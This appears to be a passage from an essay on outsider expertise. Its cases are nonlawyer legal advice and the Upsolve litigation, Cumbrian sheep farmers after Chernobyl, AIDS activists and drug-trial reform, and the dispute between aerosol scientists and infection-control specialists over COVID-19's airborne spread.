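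According to Sida Liu's review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend each other's work, Sandefur distinguished substantive expertise, which covers legal doctrine and procedure, from relational expertise, which is knowing how to deal with the people who get the work done. She estimated lawyers' impact separately for doctrine, procedure and relationships. Lawyers' knowledge made the biggest difference in the least complicated fields of law, the opposite of what we would expect if doctrine mattered most.

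Most of the advantage came from procedure and relationships. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, Sandefur describes lawyers as knowing how to "move paper around", which office to go to and when, and how to phrase things. She also says that busy eviction and immigration courts often neglect their own rules, but a lawyer's presence makes everyone stop and consider applying them.

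Lawyers did better on average than trained nonlawyer advocates, but that gap was much smaller than the gap between having a lawyer and having no representation. The studies' designs varied too much to give a precise figure for either gap. Lawyers may also choose clients with stronger cases, which would make their help look more valuable than it is. Rachlinski and Poppe (2016), in *Do Lawyers Matter?*, noted that some recent studies had found little benefit from lawyers, but concluded from a much larger body of research that lawyers help.

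Liu warns against concluding that doctrine doesn't matter. Clients in complicated fields are often companies that already know the courts well, so comparisons would show less benefit from having a lawyer. *Trial and Error* (Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark, 2017) found that experienced nonlawyers handled common procedures and basic legal ideas well, but had learned almost entirely by trial and error and could not challenge a judge on a disputed point of law or make a novel argument. They have contributory expertise in the routine work, which is most of the work in these courts, but not in changing the law.

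The ban on unauthorised practice therefore covers some of the help that is most useful and easiest to learn to give. Telling someone where and when to file a form requires no knowledge of legal theory, and it can keep them from losing a good case by filing late.

### Who may give advice

Over the past five years nearly a dozen states have loosened their rules, according to Engstrom and Knowlton. Arizona, Utah, Colorado and Oregon now license trained paraprofessionals to handle matters such as divorces without a lawyer's supervision. Washington State created the first such licence in 2012, but its Supreme Court decided in 2020 to stop issuing new ones. In August 2024 the Texas Supreme Court gave preliminary approval to a plan for licensing paraprofessionals to help poor Texans, then shelved it after receiving many objections. One objector wrote that the legal system demands skills "that only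 licensed lawyers possess".

Lawyers have a better argument than that for restricting who can give legal advice. As Rigertas notes, the restriction rests largely on the idea that the public can't judge who is qualified to advise them. Someone who eats a bad meal knows it at once and can go elsewhere, but a tenant who gets bad legal advice may not find out until she loses her home, and even then she may think that the judge was unfair or that she never had a case.

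The evidence supports the idea that clients struggle to judge legal advice. People who wrongly believe that their boss needs a reason to fire them are unlikely to notice when an adviser makes the same mistake. Moorhead and colleagues also found that solicitors did their worst work when the government paid them a fixed sum to take on a minimum number of cases. They concluded that unrestrained price competition would probably lower quality, because clients cannot see what they are losing. People often choose nonlawyers even where lawyers are free, according to research by Sandefur summarised by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. But this is weak evidence that nonlawyers do good work, because clients cannot easily judge quality and may simply like them better.

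But the argument justifies checking advisers, and a law degree is only one way to do so. That check did not work especially well in England, where a quarter of the solicitors' files fell short. A state could instead test nonlawyers only in the area they want to practise, and have experienced practitioners review their files, as Moorhead and colleagues did.

The argument also leaves out the people who get no advice. Engstrom and Knowlton report that in some places 90% to 95% of debt-collection lawsuits end in a default judgment, which the court grants because the defendant never responded. An audit of 100 debt cases in one county found that 15 contained serious errors that should have prevented such a judgment. Most of the defendants in those 15 cases probably never knew they might have won.

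New York offers a simple form for answering a debt lawsuit. Upsolve, a nonprofit, planned to train volunteers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor, to give people in this position free advice on how to fill it in. Because the volunteers would have been committing a crime by giving this advice, Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that the advice was free speech. A federal judge, Paul Crotty, blocked the state from enforcing its rules against the project. In September 2025 an appeals court overturned his order, holding that he had applied too strict a test to the state's rules.

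In March 2026 a different judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the risk of incompetent or dishonest advice was close to its highest when someone advises a person being sued. Upsolve could still publish its training guide under the rules, and its volunteers could qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if they worked under an approved, lawyer-run programme. He accepted that New York could protect clients with looser requirements, but held that the Constitution did not require it to.

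Kaplan did not find that Upsolve's volunteers would give bad advice. He considered their likely competence irrelevant because the legal question was whether the licensing rule made sense for everyone who might want to do such work. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the Supreme Court declined to take the case, which is now back before the appeals court. That court must decide whether New York has to produce evidence that advice like Upsolve's harms anyone.

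## Sheep farmers and AIDS activists: outsiders with knowledge the professionals lacked

The nonlawyers who did well in England's benefits cases had learned part of the lawyers' work, but the hill farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, knew things that government scientists had never had a reason to learn. The scientists first had a reason to do so when a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986 and officials began telling the farmers when to sell their lambs.

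### Three weeks that became 26 years

In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the uplands of Cumbria, Wales and Scotland. The government said there was no risk to health. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), on May 13 the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, or open hills, which was above the 1,000 at which it was supposed to act. On June 20 it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

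The scientists chose three weeks because a lamb gets rid of about half its caesium every 12 days. If it eats no more caesium, a lamb that starts at 1,500 becquerels falls below 1,000 in about a week and reaches about 450 in three. The scientists thought it would eat very little more, because clay binds caesium so tightly that plant roots can't take it up.

They had learned this from lowland soils. Upland soils are mostly acid and peaty, and caesium in peat stays available to plants. Grass takes it up, sheep eat the grass, and much of the caesium returns to the soil. Rain is slow to wash it away. In a study of a peaty hill soil, Cheshire cites a 1986 finding that about 90% of the caesium from nuclear weapons tests was still in the top 15 centimetres of two peats. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, found most of the Chernobyl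 caesium in the shallow layers where grass roots grow.

On July 24 the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012) gives the original total as 9,800 restricted farms and more than 4 million sheep. The ministry had released about 90% of the restricted farms in England and Wales by August 1990, but the last 335 in the country remained restricted until June 1, 2012.

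The farmers did not notice the mistake about the soil. They knew the fells were very different from a lowland farm, but they had no way of knowing how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists later said they had known this and had told the government at the time, but that physical scientists dominated the official advice and ignored them. If that is right, the ministry overlooked professionals from a neighbouring field as well as farmers.

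### What the farmers knew

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, reports in-depth interviews with the Cumbrian farmers. Many of their complaints were about grass. A hill farm has very little good grazing in the valley, so the farmer sells most of the lambs in late summer and autumn, before the grass runs out. Scientists advised farmers to keep the lambs on the valley grass, which was less contaminated, until the animals' caesium levels fell. One farmer said the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days".

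The scientists were right that caesium levels in sheep would fall when the animals came down from the fell to enclosed pasture, as Howard and Beresford (1989) found in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*. But the scientists' advice to move the sheep was unworkable because the farms didn't have enough grass, and grazing the valley bare would have hurt the ewes that were to produce the next year's lambs.

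From August, farmers could sell sheep that were over the limit if they marked them with paint, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought many of them, waited for the caesium to clear, and sold them at a large profit. Some hill farmers who had followed the advice to wait found they had missed the deadline for compensation. Another official suggested buying fodder, such as straw, for the sheep, which astonished a farmer who had never heard of a sheep that would eat straw.

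Scientists also tested bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, by spreading different amounts on fenced plots of fell and measuring the sheep that grazed them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. Wynne writes that the scientists ignored this and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reason the farmers had given.

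That explanation rests on Wynne's account, and fences may not have been the only problem. In a trial reported in *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989), ewes on repeatedly treated pasture lost 18% of their body weight and ate 39% less. The clay itself may have put them off the grass. In January 1988 a minister told Parliament that bentonite could reduce caesium in animals but that nobody yet had a practicable way to use it generally (Hansard, 1988).

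### What the farmers suspected

The farmers also had a theory about where the caesium came from, though they had no special training or experience in that question. The Sellafield nuclear complex stands on the coast below the restricted fells. In 1957 a reactor at the site, then called Windscale, caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities kept many of the details secret for decades. By September 1986 the restricted area was a crescent almost centred on Sellafield. Many farmers concluded that the contamination was older than the Chernobyl accident and that officials were using Chernobyl to hide this.

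Government scientists responded by measuring two radioactive forms of caesium. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and caesium-134 takes about two. Fresh fallout contains plenty of both, but in old fallout the caesium-134 has nearly gone. The scientists found plenty of caesium-134 on the fells, called it the Chernobyl fingerprint, and told public meetings that Sellafield was not to blame.

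The test showed that some of the caesium came from Chernobyl, but not that all of it did. Chernobyl fallout began with about 0.53 units of caesium-134 for each unit of caesium-137. If a soil sample has a ratio of 0.22 after correction for decay since 1986, Chernobyl supplied about 0.22/0.53, or two-fifths, of its caesium-137. In *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium* (1992), Beresford, Howard and colleagues used this method at two Cumbrian sites and found that 59% and 44% of the caesium-137 was older than Chernobyl. Horrill and Howard put the older share at 17%, 38% and 34% on their three pastures.

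So the farmers were right that the fells had been contaminated before 1986, and the scientists had been wrong to speak as if the matter were simple. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that the 1957 fire had significantly raised radioactivity in Cumbria's soil (Hansard). By then, according to Beresford and colleagues, plants were taking up the old caesium in the topsoil about as readily as the new, so the old caesium was helping to keep the sheep over the limit.

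But Chernobyl had supplied most of the caesium-137 at four of these five sites, and the older caesium included fallout from weapons tests, which these figures don't separate from Windscale's. The location of the restricted farms also counts against the farmers' theory, because Cumbria should have had the most if Sellafield had been the main cause. Wales began with about three times as many restricted farms as England, and of the 335 farms still restricted in 2012, 327 were in North Wales and eight in Cumbria.

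The farmers asked a good question about Sellafield, whether or not they were right about it. They asked the ministry for caesium measurements taken on the fell tops before the accident. The ministry sent a document with only later data, and then older figures for the coastal strip. Nobody had monitored the fells. The farmers had also seen the same scientists confidently predict no effects, then a three-week ban, and admit no mistake when either prediction failed. "They keep rushing to conclusions before the conclusion has been reached," one farmer said.

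Few of the farmers said any of this in public, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. An official who knew them only from meetings could easily have taken their silence for agreement.

*Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that included Wynne's study, draws a less flattering lesson. It acknowledges the false soil model and the failed experiment, but says that the local people in the book's studies had great difficulty understanding the science and were generally suspicious of experts. Both descriptions fit. Some farmers believed both that the scientists had known all along how long the caesium would last and that they were too ignorant to know.

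Relations improved slowly, beginning with scientists who lived locally and admitted what they did not know. By the end, the two sides had almost reversed their positions. The Food Standards Agency calculated that even people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted farms would receive at most about a fifth of the recommended yearly limit of radiation, and explained that 1,000 becquerels had never been a line between safe and unsafe meat. Several farmers, mostly Welsh, accepted that the meat was safe but opposed lifting the controls because they feared consumers would not understand.

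### Patients who learned the science

The farmers never learned to argue about caesium chemistry, but American AIDS activists learned the professionals' subject because they wanted to change how researchers tested drugs.

In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. In the trial behind that decision, 19 patients taking a placebo, or dummy pill, had died, compared with one taking AZT. Joining a trial was the only legal way to get most other experimental drugs, and many patients did not qualify or did not have time to wait.

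Part of the dispute was about who should decide which risks were acceptable. Martin Delaney, who led the San Francisco activist group Project Inform, had taken part in a trial that cured his hepatitis but damaged the nerves in his feet. Researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. He wanted patients to make such choices, and virologists have no special authority on which risks are acceptable.

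Other objections were about scientific method. *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), describes how activists gained enough credibility that researchers listened to them. Mark Harrington, a member of the New York protest group ACT UP, was a writer with no scientific training. He listed the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a glossary of more than 50 pages. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught other members how drug trials worked. The activists read trial plans, went to conferences, and knew what patients did when researchers were not present.

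Some patients in trials shared their pills so that everyone would get some of the real drug. Others paid chemists to find out whether they had the placebo, or secretly took other medicines. These practices can ruin a trial. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%. If half of the placebo group secretly takes it, that group's death rate falls to 15%, and the drug appears to prevent half as many deaths as it does. The activists argued that patients would follow the rules if researchers wrote rules they could accept. This argument was stronger than an appeal to compassion alone because it gave researchers a reason to change based on their own aims.

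Activists particularly objected to trials that barred participants from taking other medicines. Researchers imposed this rule to be sure that any effect came from the drug under test. But many people with AIDS were dying of a form of pneumonia that doctors could often prevent, so participants who followed the rule risked their lives. The activists were right that prevention worked. In 1989 the FDA approved inhaled pentamidine to prevent this pneumonia, relying on a trial that community doctors in San Francisco had run.

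The activists also criticised trials that admitted only patients who were similar to one another and had taken no earlier treatment. Such trials can detect an effect with fewer people, but doctors then have to guess whether the drug will work for other patients. Medical researchers had already been arguing about this. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alvan Feinstein had contrasted uniform, "fastidious" trials with "pragmatic" ones, which test treatments in conditions like those of ordinary practice. The activists took the pragmatic side and found allies among government statisticians, who invited them to meetings. In 1990 statisticians led by David Byar recommended in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that AIDS trials admit a wider range of patients and give them more flexibility to take other treatments.

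Researchers also had practical reasons to make concessions. They needed volunteers, whom activists could encourage or discourage, and ACT UP had held large protests at the FDA in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990. So the concessions don't prove that the activists were right. Respected statisticians had reached similar conclusions without pressure from protesters, which is better evidence.

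The rules then changed quickly. From 1989, people who could not join trials of the drug ddI could get it from the manufacturer while the trials continued, and more than 20,000 did. This arrangement, called the parallel track, became formal government policy in 1992. The same year, the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. Activists also gained seats on the committees that planned government AIDS trials.

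### Doubts about early access

Accelerated approval depends on surrogate markers, measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as how long they live. For HIV drugs the main marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. A trial that measures CD4 counts can finish much sooner than one that measures survival, but it helps patients only if a drug that raises the count also keeps people alive.

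In 1989 an American trial found that AZT delayed illness in infected people who did not yet have symptoms, and the FDA soon approved it for many of them. The European Concorde trial then followed 1,749 such people, some of whom started AZT at once while others waited until they became ill. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited, a difference small enough to be chance. AZT temporarily helped people who were already very ill, but starting it early had not lengthened lives, although the higher CD4 counts had suggested it would.

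Some activists concluded that they had won faster access to drugs without finding out how well the drugs worked. Harrington and others had left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group. In 1994 the group urged the FDA to wait for a large trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs. Other activists were furious that people who had demanded faster access were now asking for a delay.

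The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995. The first version was poorly absorbed, so some of the group's caution was justified. But combinations that included the new class of drugs worked so well that the American death rate from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, so a long delay for the whole class would have led to many more deaths. The amount of virus in the blood turned out to be a much better guide than CD4 counts alone.

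The activists may have changed their minds because they learned more about trials and saw a real problem, or because they spent so long with researchers that they adopted the researchers' priorities. Epstein notes that learning the science distanced the activists who had mastered it from the other patients they spoke for. Concorde shows that the problem was real, whether or not the activists had adopted the researchers' priorities.

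### Were they laypeople?

Collins and Evans use both cases to argue that sociologists had drawn the wrong lesson from Wynne's work. They say the Cumbrian farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, so the story is about two groups of experts who failed to combine what they knew, and does not show, as many had thought, that the public has scientific expertise. In their terms, the farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep but lacked the interactional expertise to put it to scientists in a form the scientists would accept.

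Collins and Evans add that only one side needs to learn the other's language. The ministry's scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them, or someone who understood both sides could have translated. The AIDS activists learned the scientists' language themselves, and Collins and Evans note that researchers let them in only after they had.

A thought experiment shows the difference between expertise and having something at stake. Suppose that, just before the Chernobyl accident, London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a weekend retreat and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have the most to lose and a right to be heard, but they would know nothing about sheep. The scientists would still need the farmers' advice, even though the farmers no longer owned the farms.

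On this view the public should sometimes have less say. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone unconvinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other experts objected that the organisers had removed rails beyond the point of impact that might have pierced the flask, and wheels from the flask's wagon that might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Viewers could not have known that those details mattered, so they needed experts who did not work for the board.

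Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, replied in *Social Studies of Science* in 2003. Wynne objected that Collins and Evans assume a public issue has already been defined as a technical question, and then ask who is qualified to answer it. He thought people disagree first about what the question is. Jasanoff argued that courts, agencies and political cultures help decide who counts as an expert, so expertise cannot be a neutral test of who may take part. She saw public participation as a way to hold experts to account as well as a source of useful knowledge.

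The Cumbrian case partly supports this objection. Officials asked how soon the caesium would fall below 1,000 becquerels. The farmers also wanted to know who would pay if the forecast was wrong, and why nobody had measured the fells after 1957. If officials had consulted them only as sheep specialists, there would have been little room for either question.

Collins and Evans accept that people without expertise have political rights, but they want to keep those rights separate from the technical part of a decision. That distinction is useful in Cumbria. A farmer had every right to demand measurements, but his opinion about how much caesium came from Windscale was worth much less than his opinion about fenced sheep. Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with a skill they call discrimination, the ability to judge from experience whether a source deserves trust. The farmers relied largely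 on this skill when they doubted officials who had been wrong twice, though it can't be used to identify the isotope in the soil.

### Passing as an insider

The imitation game, in which Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, tests how much people can learn from talk alone. Its early rounds compared groups with different opportunities to listen to one another. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about colour, so they should be able to pass as people with normal colour vision. Most people with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people describe their experience, so they should find it harder to pass as colour-blind. Few people spend much time with those who have perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, so someone without it should fail to pass as having it.

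Collins, Evans and two colleagues reported in 2006 that, broadly, people who had spent long enough around a group's conversations could answer like its members, and people who had not were usually caught. Collins and Evans later ran versions with blind and sighted people, gay and straight people, and Christians and secular students. Any impostor does better when the judge asks poor questions, so the experiments are better evidence of which groups pass more easily than of exactly how often they pass.

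The pattern helps explain why a few public meetings were not enough for either side in Cumbria to understand the other, while AIDS activists who spent years among researchers could argue with them on equal terms. It also suggests that professionals could use an imitation game to test their own understanding. An official who thinks sheep eat straw would soon fail one judged by a hill farmer, and it would have been useful to learn that before advising the farmer.

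The game tests how people talk, however, and people can discuss a subject fluently and still be wrong about it. By 1994 the activists who wanted saquinavir made available quickly and those who wanted a larger trial first could both discuss surrogate markers with the FDA's experts, but they still disagreed about what the agency should do.

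## Infection control: aerosol scientists and the airborne spread of COVID-19

The outsiders who challenged the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020 were already established scientists, unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who had no scientific credentials, and the AIDS activists, who spent years learning to argue like researchers. The 2020 challengers were aerosol scientists, who study small particles suspended in air, and most were engineers, chemists or physicists. Their view of how people catch COVID-19 differed from that of specialists in infection control, the part of medicine concerned with stopping diseases from spreading, especially in hospitals.

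Infection control specialists thought the virus travelled mainly in drops from coughs and speech, which land on nearby faces or on surfaces that people then touch. If so, staying a metre or two apart, washing hands and wiping surfaces would prevent most infections. Aerosol scientists thought people mainly caught it by breathing in particles that can float for minutes or hours. In that case, people sharing a room also needed fresh or filtered air, and nurses needed respirators, which seal against the face, instead of looser surgical masks.

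### Four years of changing guidance

On February 11, 2020, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters that the new virus was airborne. Shortly afterwards he apologised for using "the military word" and said he had meant that the virus spread by droplets, as Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021) recount in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. On March 28 the WHO posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media and called the opposite view misinformation. The WHO made an exception for a few medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube.

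There was already some evidence against the post. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) note in *How did we get here* that infections among hospital staff in Wuhan fell sharply once the hospitals took full precautions against airborne spread. By early March, researchers had also found the virus's genetic material on air vents in hospital rooms. Neither finding was conclusive, because hospitals were changing many things at once and genetic material can come from dead virus. But they were reason enough not to state as fact that the virus wasn't airborne.

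Some official advisers also disagreed with the WHO. Barry Jones of CATA, a British alliance that campaigned for better protection of health workers, testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a modelling group had told the government's scientific advisers on April 14, 2020 that the virus probably spread by aerosol. He said the people who wrote the hospital guidance ignored this.

In July Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist in Brisbane, and Donald Milton, who studies airborne infection at the University of Maryland, published an appeal to health authorities with the backing of 239 scientists. They argued that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people release the virus in particles small enough to stay in the air.

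A professor on the WHO's infection prevention committee told the news site Live Science that most of the appeal's signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies" without a broad understanding of how diseases spread. A WHO official asked in *Nature* why theories of airborne spread came mainly from engineers and aerobiologists when most clinicians and epidemiologists did not think the same. The chief health officer of British Columbia called the appeal a tempest in a teapot. The first two remarks are clear examples of the assumption that outsiders misunderstand the field, since both attribute the disagreement to the critics' training.

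Three days after the appeal, the WHO published a scientific brief concluding that nobody had demonstrated this kind of transmission. Its position then changed in small steps, which Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. By November 2020 the WHO was recommending ventilation, which does little against drops that fall to the floor. On April 30, 2021 it accepted that aerosols were important, but it did not use the word "airborne" until December 2021, on a page of its website. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted a statement accepting airborne spread in September 2020, took it down three days later, and acknowledged the importance of inhaled aerosols in May 2021.

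The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) later stopped separating droplets from aerosols by size. It describes "infectious respiratory particles" in a continuous range of sizes, which people can inhale at short or long distances. According to *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the earlier mixture of definitions had caused confusion about how COVID-19 was spreading.

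### How long a droplet stays in the air

The WHO's 2020 guidance put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns, or five thousandths of a millimetre. Larger particles supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two, a claim that anyone who knows some school physics can check.

A falling droplet quickly reaches a steady speed at which air resistance balances its weight. For small droplets, Stokes' law gives this speed as

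v = ρgd² / 18μ

where ρ is the density of the droplet, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the droplet's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. For water in air at room temperature, ρ is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is about 0.000018 pascal-seconds. A 5-micron droplet therefore falls at about three-quarters of a millimetre per second. From a height of 1.5 metres, roughly that of an adult's mouth, it takes about 33 minutes to reach the floor.

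A droplet's falling speed increases with the square of its diameter, so a 100-micron droplet, which is 20 times as wide as a 5-micron one, falls 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds.

These times are for still air, but Randall and colleagues point out that indoor air always moves, at a few centimetres per second or more. By Stokes' law, a 20-micron droplet, which is large under the 5-micron rule, would stay in the air for about two minutes, and a draught of 5 centimetres per second would carry it six metres in that time. Real droplets also evaporate and shrink, and they leave the mouth inside a warm, turbulent cloud of breath that carries them further.

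The right boundary is closer to 100 microns. Jimenez and colleagues put it between 60 and 100, depending on conditions, so the official figure was too low by a factor of more than a thousand in particle mass. They add that people can inhale particles up to about 100 microns wide. In an ordinary conversation, a drop must be larger than about 300 microns to have enough momentum to hit the other person's face.

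The calculation shows which particles can reach someone's nose, but not whether they carry enough live virus to make the person ill. Infection control specialists were entitled to ask for evidence of that.

### Where the 5 microns came from

Many guidelines gave no source for the 5-micron boundary. The citations in the others often led back to William Wells, a Harvard engineer who studied airborne infection in the 1930s with his wife Mildred, a physician. But Wells put the boundary at 100 microns, because larger drops hit the ground before they dry, while smaller ones dry into particles that float. The 5-micron figure doesn't appear in his 1934 papers.

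Randall, who worked in Virginia Tech's English department, and Ewing, a historian there, traced the citations back with two aerosol scientists and a specialist in fluid dynamics. They found that the number probably came from lung research. Studies of industrial dust in the 1930s and 1940s had suggested that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lung, where tuberculosis takes hold.

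In 1962 Wells's collaborators published an experiment that proved tuberculosis could spread through the air. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month became infected. None did in a comparison group that breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. Tuberculosis became the standard example of an airborne disease, and the maximum size of particles that reach the deep lung seems to have become the cutoff for particles that stay in the air. COVID-19 can start in the nose and throat, so even the original reason for that cutoff did not apply to it.

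Randall and colleagues found no document in which someone openly makes this mistake, so their account of how it happened is an inference, though the error itself is certain. Infection control specialists were the outsiders on the question of which particles float, and the engineers they dismissed had the contributory expertise.

### The best case for infection control

The professionals had better arguments than their remarks about ventilation companies suggest, including one from the history of their field. For centuries doctors had wrongly blamed miasma, or bad air, for cholera, which spreads in water; malaria, which mosquitoes carry; and childbed fever, which doctors spread on their hands. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in an influential 1910 book that most infections pass by contact or by spray at close range. He feared that people would not bother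 to avoid contact if they believed the air would infect them anyway. His methods cut infections in a new hospital.

To doctors trained in this tradition, a claim that a disease was in the air sounded like an old mistake, as a beginner's error about motion does to a physicist. The Wellses met this reaction in the 1930s. But Chapin had little evidence against airborne spread and rejected the idea for lack of evidence in its favour. His successors did not accept that measles and chickenpox are airborne until the 1980s. This history was a reason to ask for evidence in 2020, but not to dismiss the claim.

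Infection control specialists wanted evidence from patients. In June 2020 a WHO official said that randomised trials had shown no difference between respirators and surgical masks in preventing influenza and similar infections. Laboratory findings often fail to carry over to patients, as AIDS researchers learned from AZT and CD4 counts. The chair of the WHO's expert group also pointed to a modelling study whose authors claimed it showed airborne spread and later withdrew it.

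Part of this argument still holds. A trial can test whether a respirator protects nurses better than a surgical mask, though it can't show how a virus travels. Mark Loeb and colleagues published such a trial for COVID-19 in 2022, with about 1,000 health workers. About 10.5% of those told to wear surgical masks caught the disease, compared with 9.3% of those told to wear respirators. The results were compatible with surgical masks being somewhat better than respirators or much worse. Workers could also catch the virus at home, which would hide some of any benefit from respirators.

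But the specialists did not ask for the same evidence for droplet spread. According to Jimenez and colleagues, a review published as the pandemic began found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route for any disease. The WHO commissioned a review of airborne spread that considered only whether researchers had found live virus in air samples, a standard never met for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in March 2026, calls the initial British guidance flawed because it did not properly consider airborne spread. It recommends that future guidance treat every plausible route as possible until there is enough evidence to rule it out.

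The precautions were also difficult to carry out. Respirators were scarce worldwide in early 2020, and hospitals had few rooms that keep contaminated air from escaping. After a tribunal in Quebec backed nurses who wanted respirators, 109 health professionals objected that wearing one for hours can cause headaches and skin damage. They asked for an estimate of how many workers would have to wear a respirator to prevent one infection.

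A shortage is a good reason to give respirators first to the staff at most risk, but not a reason to believe that the virus isn't airborne. In Quebec, officials forbade respirators for most care in June 2020, although the nurses' union said there were plenty and the health minister later confirmed it. Greenhalgh and colleagues observe that positions elsewhere also hardened after the shortages eased. The rule of keeping respirators for certain procedures also had a weak basis, since several studies found that breathing, talking and coughing release more aerosol than many of those procedures.

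The specialists' most persuasive argument against airborne spread was the pattern of infections. Most people caught COVID-19 at close range, and a patient in early 2020 infected two or three others on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles, which is airborne. The specialists reasoned that a virus that floated around buildings should infect many more people at a distance.

COVID-19 did spread most easily at close range, but this did not show that droplets carried it. Exhaled particles, like cigarette smoke, are thickest near the person who breathes them out, so airborne diseases also spread most easily at close range. Alexander Langmuir, who later led epidemiology at what became the CDC, made the same mistake in the 1940s. He found that less crowded barracks had less disease and took this as evidence for droplets, though more space also dilutes the airborne particles people breathe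 in. An airborne disease does not have to be highly contagious. Tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19.

The average number of people each patient infected also hid the most useful clue, which was that a few patients infected dozens of people at once, usually indoors, while most infected nobody. In May 2020 the CDC described an outbreak after a choir practice and suggested that singers had caught the virus from droplets or shared objects. Researchers later worked out who had sat where and touched what, and attributed the outbreak to virus in the air.

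*Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), a review in *Science*, suggested that the airborne route may be the main one for COVID-19 and several other diseases. The exact share of infections from each route is harder to establish, because someone close enough to be hit by drops is also breathing in aerosols. According to an evidence review released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control considered the relative role of each route unclear.

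Advice to keep apart worked fairly well for the wrong reason, which helped hide the mistake. The mistake became harmful when officials used the droplet theory to choose other measures. Schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens, and officials closed playgrounds even though outdoor air quickly disperses the virus. One district in British Columbia had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them.

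### Why the resistance lasted

Jimenez and colleagues think the main cause of the resistance to airborne transmission was intellectual. Chapin's successors taught that infection at close range proves that droplets are responsible, and hardly anyone in the field re-examined the idea. Other factors then made it harder to abandon. Droplet precautions gave the public simple rules, and a virus that falls to the ground is less frightening than one in the air. Asking people to wash their hands also cost governments less than ventilating public buildings would have. The WHO had already called the claim of airborne spread misinformation, and an adviser to one government privately said they needed an approach that would allow them "to save face".

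Greenhalgh and colleagues put more weight on power. They used the ideas of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who compared a scientific field to a game in which the most successful players decide what counts as playing well. He called the players' belief that the game is worth playing *illusio*, and this belief makes the rules hard for them to question. The researchers applied these ideas to public documents from the WHO, Britain, Canada and Japan. In the Western cases, hospital doctors who valued randomised trials above other evidence ran the important committees. The committees ranked aerosol scientists' laboratory experiments and detailed outbreak studies as weak evidence, and this ranking kept the scientists out, as Tyndall's boundary-work had kept out his rivals.

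Japan's government, by contrast, asked people on March 9, 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close conversation, and admitted that it did not yet have enough evidence for clear standards. The policy came largely from a virologist who had worked for the WHO. The virologist and a mathematician analysed early outbreaks and found that a small share of patients caused about 80% of onward infections. Japan also had experienced contact tracers, used to looking for tuberculosis clusters, and neighbours who remembered the SARS outbreak of 2003. Because of these other factors, the comparison can't show that open-minded committees made the difference.

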